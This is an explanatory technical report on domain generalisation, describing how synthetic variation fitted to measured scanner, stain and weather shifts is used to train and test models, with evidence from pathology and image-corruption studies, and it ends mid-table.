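# Domain generalisation by training on synthetic variation fitted to real shifts

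## What is the method, and what problem does it address?

A machine-learning model tends to work best on data that resemble the data it learned from. Training on synthetic variation fitted to real shifts is a way to prepare a model for recording conditions that its training data lack. Developers measure how real conditions differ from one another, build a procedure that generates synthetic data with differences of about the same kind and size, retrain the model on those data, and test it on real conditions that they kept out of the whole process.

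Suppose a classifier that sorts small patches of stained tissue into tumour and healthy was trained on glass slides digitised by two makes of scanner. A hospital then uses it with a third make, which renders purple slightly bluer, sharpens edges more and compresses its files differently. The classifier may well start to miss tumours, even though the patients and laboratory work are much the same and a pathologist would hardly notice the change in the images.

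The loss can be large. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained detectors for mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count when they grade a tumour. When training and test images came from the same scanner, the average F1 score was 0.683. When the training images came from a single other scanner, it was 0.325. (F1 combines the share of real mitoses that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct; 1 is perfect.)

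Each scanner here is a *domain*, meaning a set of conditions under which data are produced. A hospital, a camera model or a population of users can also be a domain. A *domain shift* is a difference between the data of the training domains and those of the domain where the model is used. An *acquisition shift* is a domain shift caused by how a device recorded the data rather than what it recorded. *Domain generalisation* means training a model to work on domains that contributed no training data, which is what the hospital with the third scanner needs.

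An image can be written as x = g(c, a), where c is the content (the tissue on the glass), a is the acquisition settings (colour response, sharpness, compression, stain strength) and g is the recording process. The correct label depends on c. In a pure acquisition shift, a varies between domains while the mix of tissues and the labelling rule stay the same. A developer who can imitate g reasonably well, and who knows something about how a varies among real scanners, could therefore take an old labelled slide, keep c and its label, and change a.

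### How much a new scanner costs

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, ran the broadest early comparison across kinds of medical image. They split each of seven public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images in two by scanner manufacturer, trained a convolutional network on each part and tested it on both, repeating this with ten random seeds. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). AUC was lower on the other manufacturer's images in 11 of the 14 settings. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. They suggest that the drop is smallest for CT because manufacturers have standardised it most.

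The ranking of the three is less certain than the general finding. One prostate MRI network, trained on Siemens images, dropped from 0.791 to 0.505, about the level of guessing. The other three MRI settings changed by only about −0.034 on average, a smaller drop than for X-ray, and the X-ray figure comes from a single dataset. Different manufacturers' images also came from different patients, so some of the change may not be due to the scanners.

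Those were small networks, each built for one task. Pathology has since moved to foundation models, which are large networks that a few institutions train on huge collections of unlabelled slides and that everyone else reuses as fixed feature extractors. The problem persists in these larger models. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) had 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital scanned on five machines, so that only the machine differed. They tested 14 feature extractors, 13 of them pathology models. The AUC was mostly stable across scanners, but the decisions were much less consistent. Treating the five scanners as five raters of the same patient, the researchers found agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranging from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model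 and the task. A scanner can raise every predicted probability without changing the ranking of patients. This leaves the AUC unchanged, but a clinic with a fixed cut-off will call more of its patients positive.

Staining seems to matter at least as much. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for 14 soft-tissue diagnoses on slides from one laboratory, then tested them on 813 slides stained by many hospitals, all digitised on the same make of scanner. Mean accuracy per diagnosis fell from 0.939 to 0.842 with the foundation model UNI-v2, and from 0.821 to 0.466 with an older network that had no pathology pretraining. The 813 slides came from different patients, whose cases were perhaps harder, so staining may not explain the whole fall. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues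 (2025) tested 20 foundation models on data from 34 medical centres and found robustness deficits in all of them.

Not every model has this problem. The tumour-outlining model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* had Dice scores (a measure of overlap with the correct outline) between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners. It therefore makes sense to check whether a given model has the problem before trying to fix it.

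### The four steps

The developers gather images from several real domains, called the *calibration domains*, and measure how they differ. Paired images are best for this, because when every scanner images the same slide, any differences come from the scanners. PLISM, a public collection, has sections of 46 human tissue types, prepared with 13 staining recipes and imaged on seven slide scanners, with one whole-slide image for each of the 91 combinations of stain and scanner. Its pairs are exact across scanners but only approximate across stains, because each stain needs its own slice of tissue and neighbouring slices contain slightly different cells. This step requires no diagnoses, but it does require metadata showing which scanner and stain produced each image. Developers without pairs can compare whole collections from different sites, but their measurements will then include differences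 between patients.

What they record has to be something a generator can later reproduce. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, give a worked case. H&E is the standard pair of stains: hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The researchers convert each pixel's brightness I to an optical density, OD = −log(I/I₀), where I₀ is the brightness of unobstructed light, and split it as

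OD ≈ h·H + e·E + r·R

Here H and E are the colours of the two stains, as directions in colour space; h and e are the amounts of each stain at that pixel; and r·R is a remainder. Two colours and two typical intensities describe a recording condition, and the researchers computed them for 77 combinations of stain and scanner in PLISM. The angle between the two stain colours varied more from stain to stain (a standard deviation of 3.7° on average) than from scanner to scanner (1.9°). Hematoxylin intensity varied slightly less from stain to stain (0.47) than from scanner to scanner (0.56). This step produces a table of these numbers, with a row for each real condition.

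A table like that can miss the difference that reduces a model's performance. Aubreville found that a standard distance between domains, based on how easily a classifier can tell their images apart, did not track the loss in mitosis detection. In *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset*, Wilm (2023) reports that two scanners had similar image statistics, but models trained on their data differed greatly in quality on other scanners. Wilm suspects the vendor's image processing is the cause.

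**Fit the envelope.** A *generator* is any procedure that produces altered or new training examples, such as an image transform, a physical simulation or a learned generative model. Its *envelope* is the set or distribution of settings from which the developers draw. Throughout this report, *calibration* means fitting that envelope to the measured differences. (In statistics, it also means the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.) In the stain example, the generator runs the equation above backwards: it keeps the pattern of stain across the tissue, substitutes another condition's colours or intensities, and converts the result back to an image. This step takes the table of measurements and a generator whose settings correspond to the table's columns, and produces a range to draw from. Getting a sensible range from a handful of measured scanners is a separate problem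 with several competing solutions.

The developers then retrain the classifier on generated variation, which produces a new model. This step requires labels, but only for slides they already have. The generator redraws each training slide under settings from the envelope, and the slide keeps its label because the tissue is unchanged. Much of the method's appeal is that the generator can learn variety from PLISM, which needs no tumour labels, and add it to the two-scanner training slides, which have tumour labels but very little variety. The labels remain valid only if the generator preserves the diagnostic evidence, and a strong enough colour change can erase a distinction that a pathologist relies on.

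**Test on held-out real domains.** A *held-out real domain* is one that the developers used for neither training, calibration nor the choice of settings. They need labelled slides from it, and what they get is an estimate of how the model will do on a scanner it has not met. For the running example the third scanner can play this part, provided that nobody let its images into the calibration data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives an idea of what such a split costs. Its researchers set aside two of PLISM's seven scanners and three of its 13 stains, which left 50 of the 91 combinations for training. (They trained on real pairs, with no generator, and the same tissue appeared on both sides of the split, so their PLISM test covers new recording conditions but not new tissue.)

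The generator can also be used as a *probe*, or stress test, that varies a finished model's inputs to find where the model fails. Schoenpflug and colleagues built theirs for this purpose. They used four simulated staining conditions to test 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of bowel cancer. Across these conditions and the unaltered slides, the gap between a classifier's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. A probe needs few resources and can vary one thing at a time. But it is poor evidence about a model just retrained with the same generator, because of *circularity*: the model has already trained on the kind of variation being tested.

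### Neighbouring methods

Ordinary augmentation also trains on altered copies of the data, but the developer picks the range of each alteration by hand, say 20% brighter or darker, without checking it against real devices. Some alterations don't help. Guo and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to their training images and saw no benefit on scanners from another manufacturer.

Domain randomisation gives up realism in favour of very wide variation. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as exposing the model to so much variability that the real world falls somewhere inside it. It is still unclear whether this works better than using a range fitted to real shifts.

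Domain adaptation uses data from the target domain, often without labels. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022) describes the MIDOG challenge, a competition to detect mitoses in images from different scanners. The organisers included one scanner solely so that entrants could attempt domain adaptation. Domain generalisation has to manage without target data, for example when a vendor can't know which scanners its future customers will own.

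Harmonisation changes a model's inputs rather than the model itself. Stain normalisation, for instance, recolours every incoming slide to match a reference. A newer variant corrects the features that a foundation model computes. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, learn the correction from paired rescans and cut the average distance between two scanners' features by 16.3% to 38.5%. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to work. It shows that, with the stain fixed, changing the scanner shifts the whole distribution of one model's features but leaves its shape largely unchanged. However, harmonisation adds a step every time someone uses the model, and many such corrections depend on statistics from the new scanner.

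Another option is to collect more real data. Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from many hospitals to their training set of 835, and accuracy on the multi-hospital test rose significantly for four of their seven models. Where labelled slides from varied sources are easy to get, adding them is probably the first thing to try. The fitted generator is useful where measuring the variation is easier than labelling slides that cover it.

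### Shifts that a change of appearance cannot repair

The method assumes that the shift is in appearance, a. An appearance generator does not alter the content, the labels or their proportions, so it does not help when those change.

Disease prevalence is the most common example. Suppose the tissue classifier catches 90% of tumour patches and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. Where half the patches are tumour, nine in ten of its alarms are right. In a screening clinic where 5% are tumour, only about one in three is right, even though the images look the same. Training on more colours won't help with this. The remedy is a new decision threshold or a correction for the local rate.

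Labelling rules can differ as well. If one hospital counts a borderline lesion as tumour and the training hospitals did not, the same image has two correct labels, and altering the image cannot reconcile them. Hofmeijer and colleagues report a version of this argument from object detection, where matching the features of two domains is not enough if the relation between features and labels still depends on the domain. New classes are a worse problem, because recolouring slides of known tumours never produces a tumour type that was missing from the training set, and a classifier with no output for that type will assign it to another class.

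Moving to a new hospital often brings several of these changes at once, so a drop in accuracy there doesn't show that the scanner caused it. The developers can check by rescanning some of the new hospital's slides on one of the two original machines. If the errors persist, the new scanner did not cause them, and a generator fitted to scanner differences would address the wrong problem.

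## How is the range of variation fitted to real changes?

To fit the range of variation, developers first measure the settings of each real domain they have, then estimate from those few domains which settings an unmeasured domain might have. The second step tends to get less attention, although it can easily be the larger source of error when few domains have been measured.

There are four common ways to do the first job: measuring the settings directly, recording the same object on several devices, comparing the statistics of unrelated images, and training a generative model to reproduce the change.

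### Measuring the settings directly

Developers can read many settings from the device's records. The file header of a CT scan normally gives the tube voltage, the slice thickness and the name of the reconstruction filter. For anything missing from the header, a technician can scan a phantom (an object of known density and shape) or a colour target (a grid of patches of known colour).

For example, to measure the brightness gain of slide scanners, a technician scans a grey patch that should have a brightness of 100 on every scanner. If a scanner records 110, its log-gain is ln(110/100), or about 0.10. The developer then writes a generator that multiplies the brightness of each training image by eᵃ, where a is a random draw from the range of measured log-gains.

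Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call a hand-written generator like this a known model. One of theirs changes the background of handwritten digits by giving every pixel with a value of 12 or less a chosen colour, so its only settings are the amounts of red, green and blue. They consider weather too complicated for a formula, which is probably too pessimistic for fog. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, describe earlier work that rendered fog onto street scenes using a law of light attenuation and a map of distances. Training on those images helped models label the parts of real foggy scenes. Similarly, roboticists adjust a simulator's friction until its movements match recorded ones, and radio engineers tune a simulated channel to measurements.

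This method needs access to the devices or complete metadata, and it can only find differences that somebody thought to measure. Headers often give a manufacturer's own name for a filter, which can't be compared with another manufacturer's. Some devices sharpen or denoise an image according to its content, so a smooth grey phantom may not trigger the same processing as real tissue.

### Recording the same object on several devices

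When two scanners image one slide, the developer can align the images and subtract scanner A's log brightness from scanner B's at each pixel. The tissue cancels out, which leaves the difference in log-gain plus noise. Averaging over many pixels and slides reduces the noise. Alignment is the weak point, because an error of a few pixels looks much like blur, so the fitted generator will add blur that neither scanner has.

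Subtraction works if the developer already knows that the scanners differ in brightness. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, show how to fit a generator to changes that nobody can write down. They start from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, and train a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder takes both images and compresses the change between them into a short list of numbers, z.
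- The decoder D takes x and z and rebuilds x̃.
- The prior network takes only x and predicts the mean and spread of the plausible values of z.

Training reduces the rebuilding error, with a penalty when the encoder's z strays from the prior network's prediction. The penalty keeps the codes for real changes close together, so that developers can later draw new codes from the same region. The envelope for an image x, which Wong and Kolter call a learned perturbation set, is then

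S(x) = {D(x, z) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε}

where u is z after subtracting the predicted mean and dividing by the predicted spread. To choose the radius ε, they encode the pairs in a validation set and take the largest ‖u‖ they find.

They also define two measures of the set's quality. The set should contain a close match to each real altered image (the "necessary subset" property), and the real altered images should be reasonably probable under random draws from it ("sufficient likelihood"). Neither property limits what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter accept this because, for defending against attacks, they prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small. A set that is too large is less acceptable for ordinary training.

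A developer who cautiously reduces the envelope's radius may also lose whole kinds of variation, not just the extreme cases. In their experiment with small photographs and 12 kinds of computer-made corruption, cutting the radius from the full 28 to 5 removed fog, frost and snow but kept all the motion blur and JPEG compression.

The learned set improved accuracy in that experiment. A classifier trained on clean photographs got 67.0% of corrupted test photographs right. Training on the corrupted photographs themselves raised this to 87.7%, and training on random draws from the learned set raised it to 90.5%. On three corruptions missing from the generator's training data, these two kinds of training gave 85.0% and 89.6% respectively.

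Real changes in lighting gave a different result. Wong and Kolter used a dataset of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label materials such as fabric and plastic. Accuracy on new scenes was 37.2% after training with one fixed light, 41.5% with draws from the learned set, and 45.2% with the real photographs under all the lights. Developers who have labelled pairs may as well train on them directly. The generator would be more useful where the pairs have no labels and the labelled images have no pairs, but these experiments don't cover that case.

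In another of their experiments, they rotated, rescaled and moved handwritten digits at random. A single altered copy of each digit gave about as good a match as an unlimited supply (an approximation error of 0.10 against 0.11). This does not show that a few recordings are enough, because there were tens of thousands of digits, each with its own random alteration. A collection of paired slides may be just as large and still come from only five scanners.

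### Comparing the statistics of unpaired images

Without paired images, developers can still summarise each image they have and fit the range of variation to the spread of those summaries. *RandStainNA* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) does this for stained tissue. It converts each image to LAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel. It then fits a normal distribution to each of these six numbers across the training images.

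During training, the generator draws a new set of six numbers for every image and recolours the image to match. In each channel,

new value = (d_v / d_i) × (old value − m_i) + m_v

where m_i and d_i are the image's own mean and standard deviation, and m_v and d_v are the random targets. Suppose an image has a mean lightness of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the draw is 60 and 12. A pixel with a lightness of 80 becomes 1.2 × 10 + 60 = 72. The overall colour changes and the pattern of the tissue stays.

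Shen and colleagues tested this on eight types of bowel tissue, with a separate test set of 7,180 patches. ResNet-18, a standard network, was 84.2% accurate with no colour treatment and 94.4% accurate with the fitted range. With four hand-set ranges in the same colour space, its accuracy varied from 84.6% to 93.6%. The best hand-set range came within one percentage point of the fitted one, and did slightly better than it on one of the other five networks. The main benefit of fitting here seems to be avoiding a search through hand-set ranges, some of which barely improve accuracy.

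The method needs very few images to estimate the six distributions. Ten per tissue type gave 93.4%, compared with 94.0% for the whole training set. But the distributions describe variation between individual images rather than between hospitals or scanners, so part of the spread comes from the tissue itself. For example, a patch of fat is paler than a patch of densely packed tumour even when the stain and the scanner are the same.

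Comparisons between two hospitals have the same problem, and collecting more images from each does not remove it. Comparing only images of the same tissue type helps, if the images have tissue labels.

A collection can also be too uniform for this approach. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe DSU, a method that fits a normal distribution to the statistics of a network's internal activations and samples new ones from it. They report the objection that such methods have little variation to draw on when all the images come from one domain. The researchers who raised this objection instead multiply the statistics by a random factor with a mean of one, and report better results. But the width of that factor's distribution does not come from measured differences between domains, so it is closer to a hand-set range than to a fitted one.

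### Training a generative model on unpaired collections

Six colour statistics cannot describe a change such as snow. Robey and colleagues start from two unpaired collections of images, say street signs in clear weather (A) and in snow (B). They train a generator G(x, δ), where x is an image from A and δ is a short list of random numbers, aiming for outputs that together have the same distribution as B. One value of δ might add a dusting of snow to a sign, and another a blizzard. They mostly use MUNIT, a network that separates an image's content from its appearance so that it can change only the appearance.

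In one experiment, the snow generator was trained on unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2 on a five-level severity scale. A classifier trained with it was 70.7% accurate at level 5, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training on labelled images from the same two levels. At level 3 the difference was much smaller, 88.0% against 86.5%.

Robey and colleagues take the appearance of the snow from collection B, but they set the range of δ by convention rather than by measurement. In every experiment, each number in δ runs from −1 to 1, and δ has two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones. They say that this choice is not fundamental and that they intend to explore others.

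CycleGAN, another network for unpaired collections, trains one translator from A to B and another from B to A. A discriminator learns to distinguish translated images from real ones, which pushes the translations towards the distribution of B. A further penalty, |f_BA(f_AB(x)) − x|, measures how much an image changes when it is translated to B and back.

A model trained to translate images from one collection to another can add or remove signs of disease if the collections contain different mixes of patients. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained CycleGANs to turn one type of brain MRI into another. Half of the source images showed a tumour, and the share of target images with one ranged from 0% to 100% across 11 models. A separate classifier found more tumours in the translated test images as that share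 rose. When the target collection had no tumours, the model removed tumours from source images that showed them. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the effect is also plain in the images.

The training objective rewards the translators for this, since the share of tumours is part of the distribution of B. The penalty for a failed return trip doesn't reliably prevent it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of synthetic cancer images, describes evidence that CycleGAN can hide features of the source image in its output. The return translator can then recover a tumour that is no longer visible in the image. When Cohen and colleagues instead trained on pairs with a simple pixel-by-pixel error, the results depended least on the mix, but that model also failed on tumours if it had trained on none.

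Cohen and colleagues warn against using translated images for diagnosis but do not object to using them as training data. Training seems to have the same problem, though, because if the generator removes a tumour, the image is still labelled "tumour". Causal image generators, which represent the effects of scanner and anatomy separately, are one attempt to avoid this.

When a CycleGAN learns the range of variation, the result also depends partly on the random seed. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that retraining a CycleGAN with identical settings changed the appearance of tumours in its output, sometimes unacceptably.

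### From a few measured domains to a range

Suppose the developers now have one measured setting for each domain. The basic model is

y_d = μ + b_d + e_d

where y_d is the measured setting of domain d, μ is the average over all domains, b_d is how far this domain really is from the average, and e_d is the measurement error. If the deviations and the errors are independent, the variance of the measurements is τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance between domains and σ² is the variance of the error.

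A new scanner will have the setting μ + b_new. Its images won't contain the mistakes that a technician made while measuring the old scanners, so the envelope should reflect τ² and not τ² + σ². The developer estimates it by subtraction:

τ² ≈ s² − σ²

where s² is the variance of the measured values. An estimate of σ² comes from repeating the measurement, for instance on several separate batches of slides. (If y_d is the average of m independent repeats, its error variance is that of a single measurement divided by m.) Real drift, such as a lamp that dims over the year, is not measurement error and belongs in the envelope.

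In an invented example, five scanners have log-gains of −0.20, −0.05, 0.00, 0.10 and 0.25, with mean 0.02 and standard deviation s = 0.168. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.08, the estimate of τ is 0.148, so the correction is small. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate drops to 0.076. In that case, a developer who skipped the subtraction would train on variation more than twice as wide as the real variation between scanners. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the measurements are too noisy to show any difference between the scanners.

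We assume from here on that the measurement error is negligible. The obvious envelope runs from the lowest observed log-gain to the highest, −0.20 to 0.25. A sixth scanner falls outside it only if it has the lowest or highest log-gain of the six. If the sixth scanner is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that it is as likely as each of them to have any given rank, it has a probability of 2/(5+1), or one third, of doing so. This holds for any distribution, as long as there are no ties. To reduce the probability to 5%, the developer would need to measure 39 scanners.

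If log-gains follow a normal distribution, the developer can calculate a 95% prediction interval for the next scanner:

0.02 ± 2.776 × 0.168 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ −0.49 to 0.53

In terms of gain, the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.70, which is over twice as wide as the five scanners' observed range of 0.82 to 1.28. It is so wide mostly because five values are too few to estimate the spread precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.10 to 0.48. The multiplier is 2.776 to allow for this uncertainty, and would be 1.96 if the standard deviation were known exactly.

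Researchers must also decide whether to train on the whole interval. A gain of 1.70 would be as common in training as a gain near 1 if gains were drawn uniformly, but rare if they were drawn from a normal distribution. The choice of distribution made little difference for Shen and colleagues, who measured 94.0% with normal draws, 93.0% with uniform draws and 92.5% with draws from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one.

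Coverage gets worse with more settings. If three settings vary independently and five scanners have been observed, a sixth lies within all three observed ranges with probability (4/6)³, about 30%. Getting this to 95% would take about 117 scanners. More images per scanner don't help, because coverage depends on the number of scanners. PLISM has thousands of paired patches but only seven scanners, so an eighth would fall outside the observed range of any given setting a quarter of the time. Wong and Kolter's rule for the radius has the same limit. The largest distance over thousands of pairs is a stable figure, but it describes only the scanners those pairs came from.

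Exchangeability is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for a scanner similar in type and period to those already measured, but doubtful for a new manufacturer's first product. The calculations above don't cover a new manufacturer, so developers who expect one have a reason to train on a wider range than the interval.

### Settings that vary together

The 30% figure assumes that the three settings vary independently, but settings are often related. For example, a laboratory that cuts thicker sections will tend to get more of both stains in each pixel. If the three settings always rose and fell together, a scanner within the observed range for one would be within the range for all three, and the probability would go back up to 67%.

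Correlation between parameters affects what the generator should draw. Suppose the intensities of two stains, each in units of its own standard deviation, have a correlation of 0.9. The region that holds 95% of real laboratories is then a long, thin ellipse along the diagonal, while the same region for independent draws is a circle. The ellipse has only 44% of the circle's area, so many of the draws are combinations that hardly any laboratory produces, such as very strong hematoxylin with very weak eosin. The ellipse is also 38% longer than the circle along the diagonal, so independent draws miss some laboratories where both stains are strong. A larger circle would cover more of these laboratories but would also include more of the unrealistic combinations.

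The remedy is to fit a joint distribution, with a covariance for each pair of settings, because settings can vary together. A heavier stain, for example, can make tissue both darker and more strongly coloured. Shen and colleagues draw their settings independently and justify this by saying that the LAB channels are orthogonal, but values on orthogonal axes can still be correlated.

A joint distribution needs more data, however. Three settings require estimates of six variances and covariances, while ten settings require 55. Five scanners can show variation in at most four independent directions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them for ten settings would have zero variance in at least six directions, even if scanners do vary there. Developers can cut the number of settings or pull the estimated correlations towards zero. They can also pick a real scanner at random, use its whole row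 of settings, and add a little noise to each. This keeps realistic combinations together without estimating correlations, but the resulting settings stay close to those of the scanners in the table.

### Checking that the output is realistic

Good settings can still produce poor images if the generator is crude. Ruck and colleagues compared two ways to check the output. They used six tools to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken by car cameras on clear days. Two were libraries of hand-written effects, and four were AI image editors.

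Their statistical check uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a pretrained vision network represents an image. For each condition they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the embeddings of real photographs, with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. The distance of a generated image with embedding v from that condition is

d_k(v) = √((v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (v − μ_k))

which counts a deviation as large if real photographs rarely deviate in that direction. They then subtracted the image's distance from a distribution fitted to all the bad-weather photographs together, so that features common to any street scene would largely cancel.

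The other check used a jury of three vision-language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model compared the original with the altered version and accepted the alteration only if the weather was convincing and the scene was otherwise unchanged.

The AI editors did better on both checks. The jury accepted 94.8% of the images from the best editor, Qwen, and 26.3% of those from the better library, imgaug. Average distances, measured with the network CLIP, ranged from 46.5 to 99.9 for the editors and were 201.5 for imgaug. Fog was an exception, with the libraries' images passing more than 60% of the time, perhaps because fog is largely a loss of contrast.

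The two checks give different results on some details. OpenAI's editor had the smallest average distance but came third with the jury. At night, every tool's images were at least 65 times as far from the real distribution as held-out real photographs were, yet the jury accepted 95.8% of the night images from the two best editors. Ruck and colleagues suspect that the embeddings give too much weight to overall brightness and colour. Gemini accepted 43.8% of the generated images and Claude 75.9%, but the order of the four editors was the same whichever jurors were counted, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

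The jury also accepted only 91.7% of real snow photographs, slightly fewer than the 92.5% it accepted from two of the editors. No human raters took part, and the jurors saw each real photograph alone and judged only the weather. The generated snow may have been heavier and easier to recognise, so its higher acceptance rate does not show that it is as good as real snow.

Ruck and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their results don't show which tool produces the best training data. Both checks score one image at a time, so a tool that added the same moderate snowfall to every street could do well on both. The distance d_k is smallest for an image at the exact average of the real ones. Training on such images would add very little variation. To check whether the envelope is wide enough, developers have to compare the spread of the generated images with the spread across real domains.

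Another reason for caution is that an edit can make an image's label wrong, for example by removing a pedestrian while changing the weather. Most of the rejected images from Qwen and from OpenAI's editor failed only because the scene had changed, while 97.5% of imgaug's rejected images failed only because they looked artificial. An artificial-looking image with a correct label could well be a better training example than a realistic one with a wrong label.

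Some evidence suggests that the quality of the generator matters for training. Robey and colleagues saved a generator at eight points, from 10 to 4,000 steps into its training, and trained classifiers with each version. Later versions gave higher accuracy on real high-contrast photographs of house numbers. The earliest version produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained without a generator. But the later versions also preserved the digits better, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from realistic contrast and how much from keeping the digits intact.

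## What does a test show when its generator also trained the model?

Suppose developers test the tissue classifier with a stain generator and find that it misses 30% of tumours when the eosin is weak. They retrain it on weak-eosin images from the same generator and repeat the test, and it misses only 6%. The classifier has become better at the generator's weak-eosin images, but it may be no better on slides from a laboratory whose eosin really is weak.

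The *synthetic gain* is the fall in a model's error on generated variation after retraining. The *real gain* is the fall in its error on held-out real domains:

synthetic gain = E_gen(before) − E_gen(after)

real gain = E_real(before) − E_real(after)

In the example, the gain on synthetic data is 24 percentage points, and the gain on real data is unknown. Circularity is a problem because people may be tempted to report the synthetic gain as if it were the real one.

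### Why the synthetic gain can be large and the real gain zero

Suppose a linear classifier gives an image with features x the score w·x, and reports a tumour if the score is high enough. If the generator moves the features by a random amount t along a unit vector v, the score changes by t(w·v). Since t is independent of the label, retraining pushes w·v towards zero.

Now suppose a real scanner moves the features by an amount r in a direction u, at an angle θ to v. The change in the score is

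r(w·u) = r[cos θ (w·v) + sin θ (w·n)]

where n is the part of u at right angles to v, scaled to length 1. Retraining removes the first term and does nothing about the second. If w·v and w·n both start at 1 and w·n stays there, the scanner's effect on the score disappears when θ is 0°, falls by 63% at 30° and by 37% at 60°, and stays the same at 90°. The synthetic gain is identical in all four cases, because it doesn't depend on u. The real gain can even be negative, since a classifier that stops using some features may rely more on others that the new scanner alters.

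A deep network can also learn to treat generated images differently from real ones, because many generators leave a trace, such as a slightly smoothed texture. The network could learn one rule for images with that trace and keep its old rule, with its weaknesses, for real images.

### Ways in which a test can overlap with training

Training and testing clearly overlap when developers use the same transform and settings for both, such as eosin at 60% of its normal intensity. Even with new slides, the test then only measures whether the classifier has learned to cope with that one alteration.

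Testing at 50% and 70% is somewhat better, because success there suggests that the classifier has learned a range rather than a few points. But every image still comes from the same equation. If the equation weakens the stain evenly across the slide while real stain fades in patches, the test has the same fault as the training data.

Developers may therefore switch to a different transform. This helps less if the two transforms produce similar images. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks much like one with motion blur, even though the two programs may share no code.

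The overlap is hardest to notice when two quite different generators are fitted to the same real data. For example, developers might train a model with a recolouring equation fitted to PLISM and test it with a CycleGAN also fitted to PLISM. The two methods make different mistakes, but both are based on the same seven scanners. If an eighth scanner sharpens edges in a way the other seven don't, neither generator will reproduce that effect.

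Sometimes the generator is the same process that causes the real shift. If a hospital's archive compresses its slides with a standard JPEG program, developers can run that program with the same settings on their test images. The angle θ is then zero, and a test with the training generator is about as good as a real one if the slides are new.

### How much similarity matters

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) measures how much a good test score depends on the similarity between the training and test transforms. It uses computer-made corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog. Researchers in this field usually remove the test corruptions from the training augmentations, but Mintun and colleagues suspected that this was not enough.

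They describe each transform t by its average effect on a network's features:

f(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

Here φ(x) is the vector of last-hidden-layer activations in a network trained with only ordinary augmentation. Two transforms are similar if they change these activations in a similar way, regardless of how they are implemented.

A training scheme produces many different transforms, so they then define the *minimal sample distance* between a scheme and a corruption:

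d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

A is a large random sample of the scheme's transforms, and c ranges over random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled transform is close to the typical corruption.

They chose the minimum rather than a comparison of averages because of a small experiment, in which they trained on a mixture of impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and motion blur, and tested on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained the noise. A few similar images in a large training set may therefore be enough to compromise a test's independence.

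For the main experiment they took nine simple transforms, five geometric and four of colour, and used every subset as a training scheme, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption tended to have lower error on it. The correlation was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and lowest for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). They suggest that their features represent brightness poorly.

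If augmentations succeed on a benchmark largely because they resemble its corruptions, they should help less on a benchmark with dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by writing 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, the standard set of corruptions for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and called the result ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

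| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Improvement on C (points) | Improvement on C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
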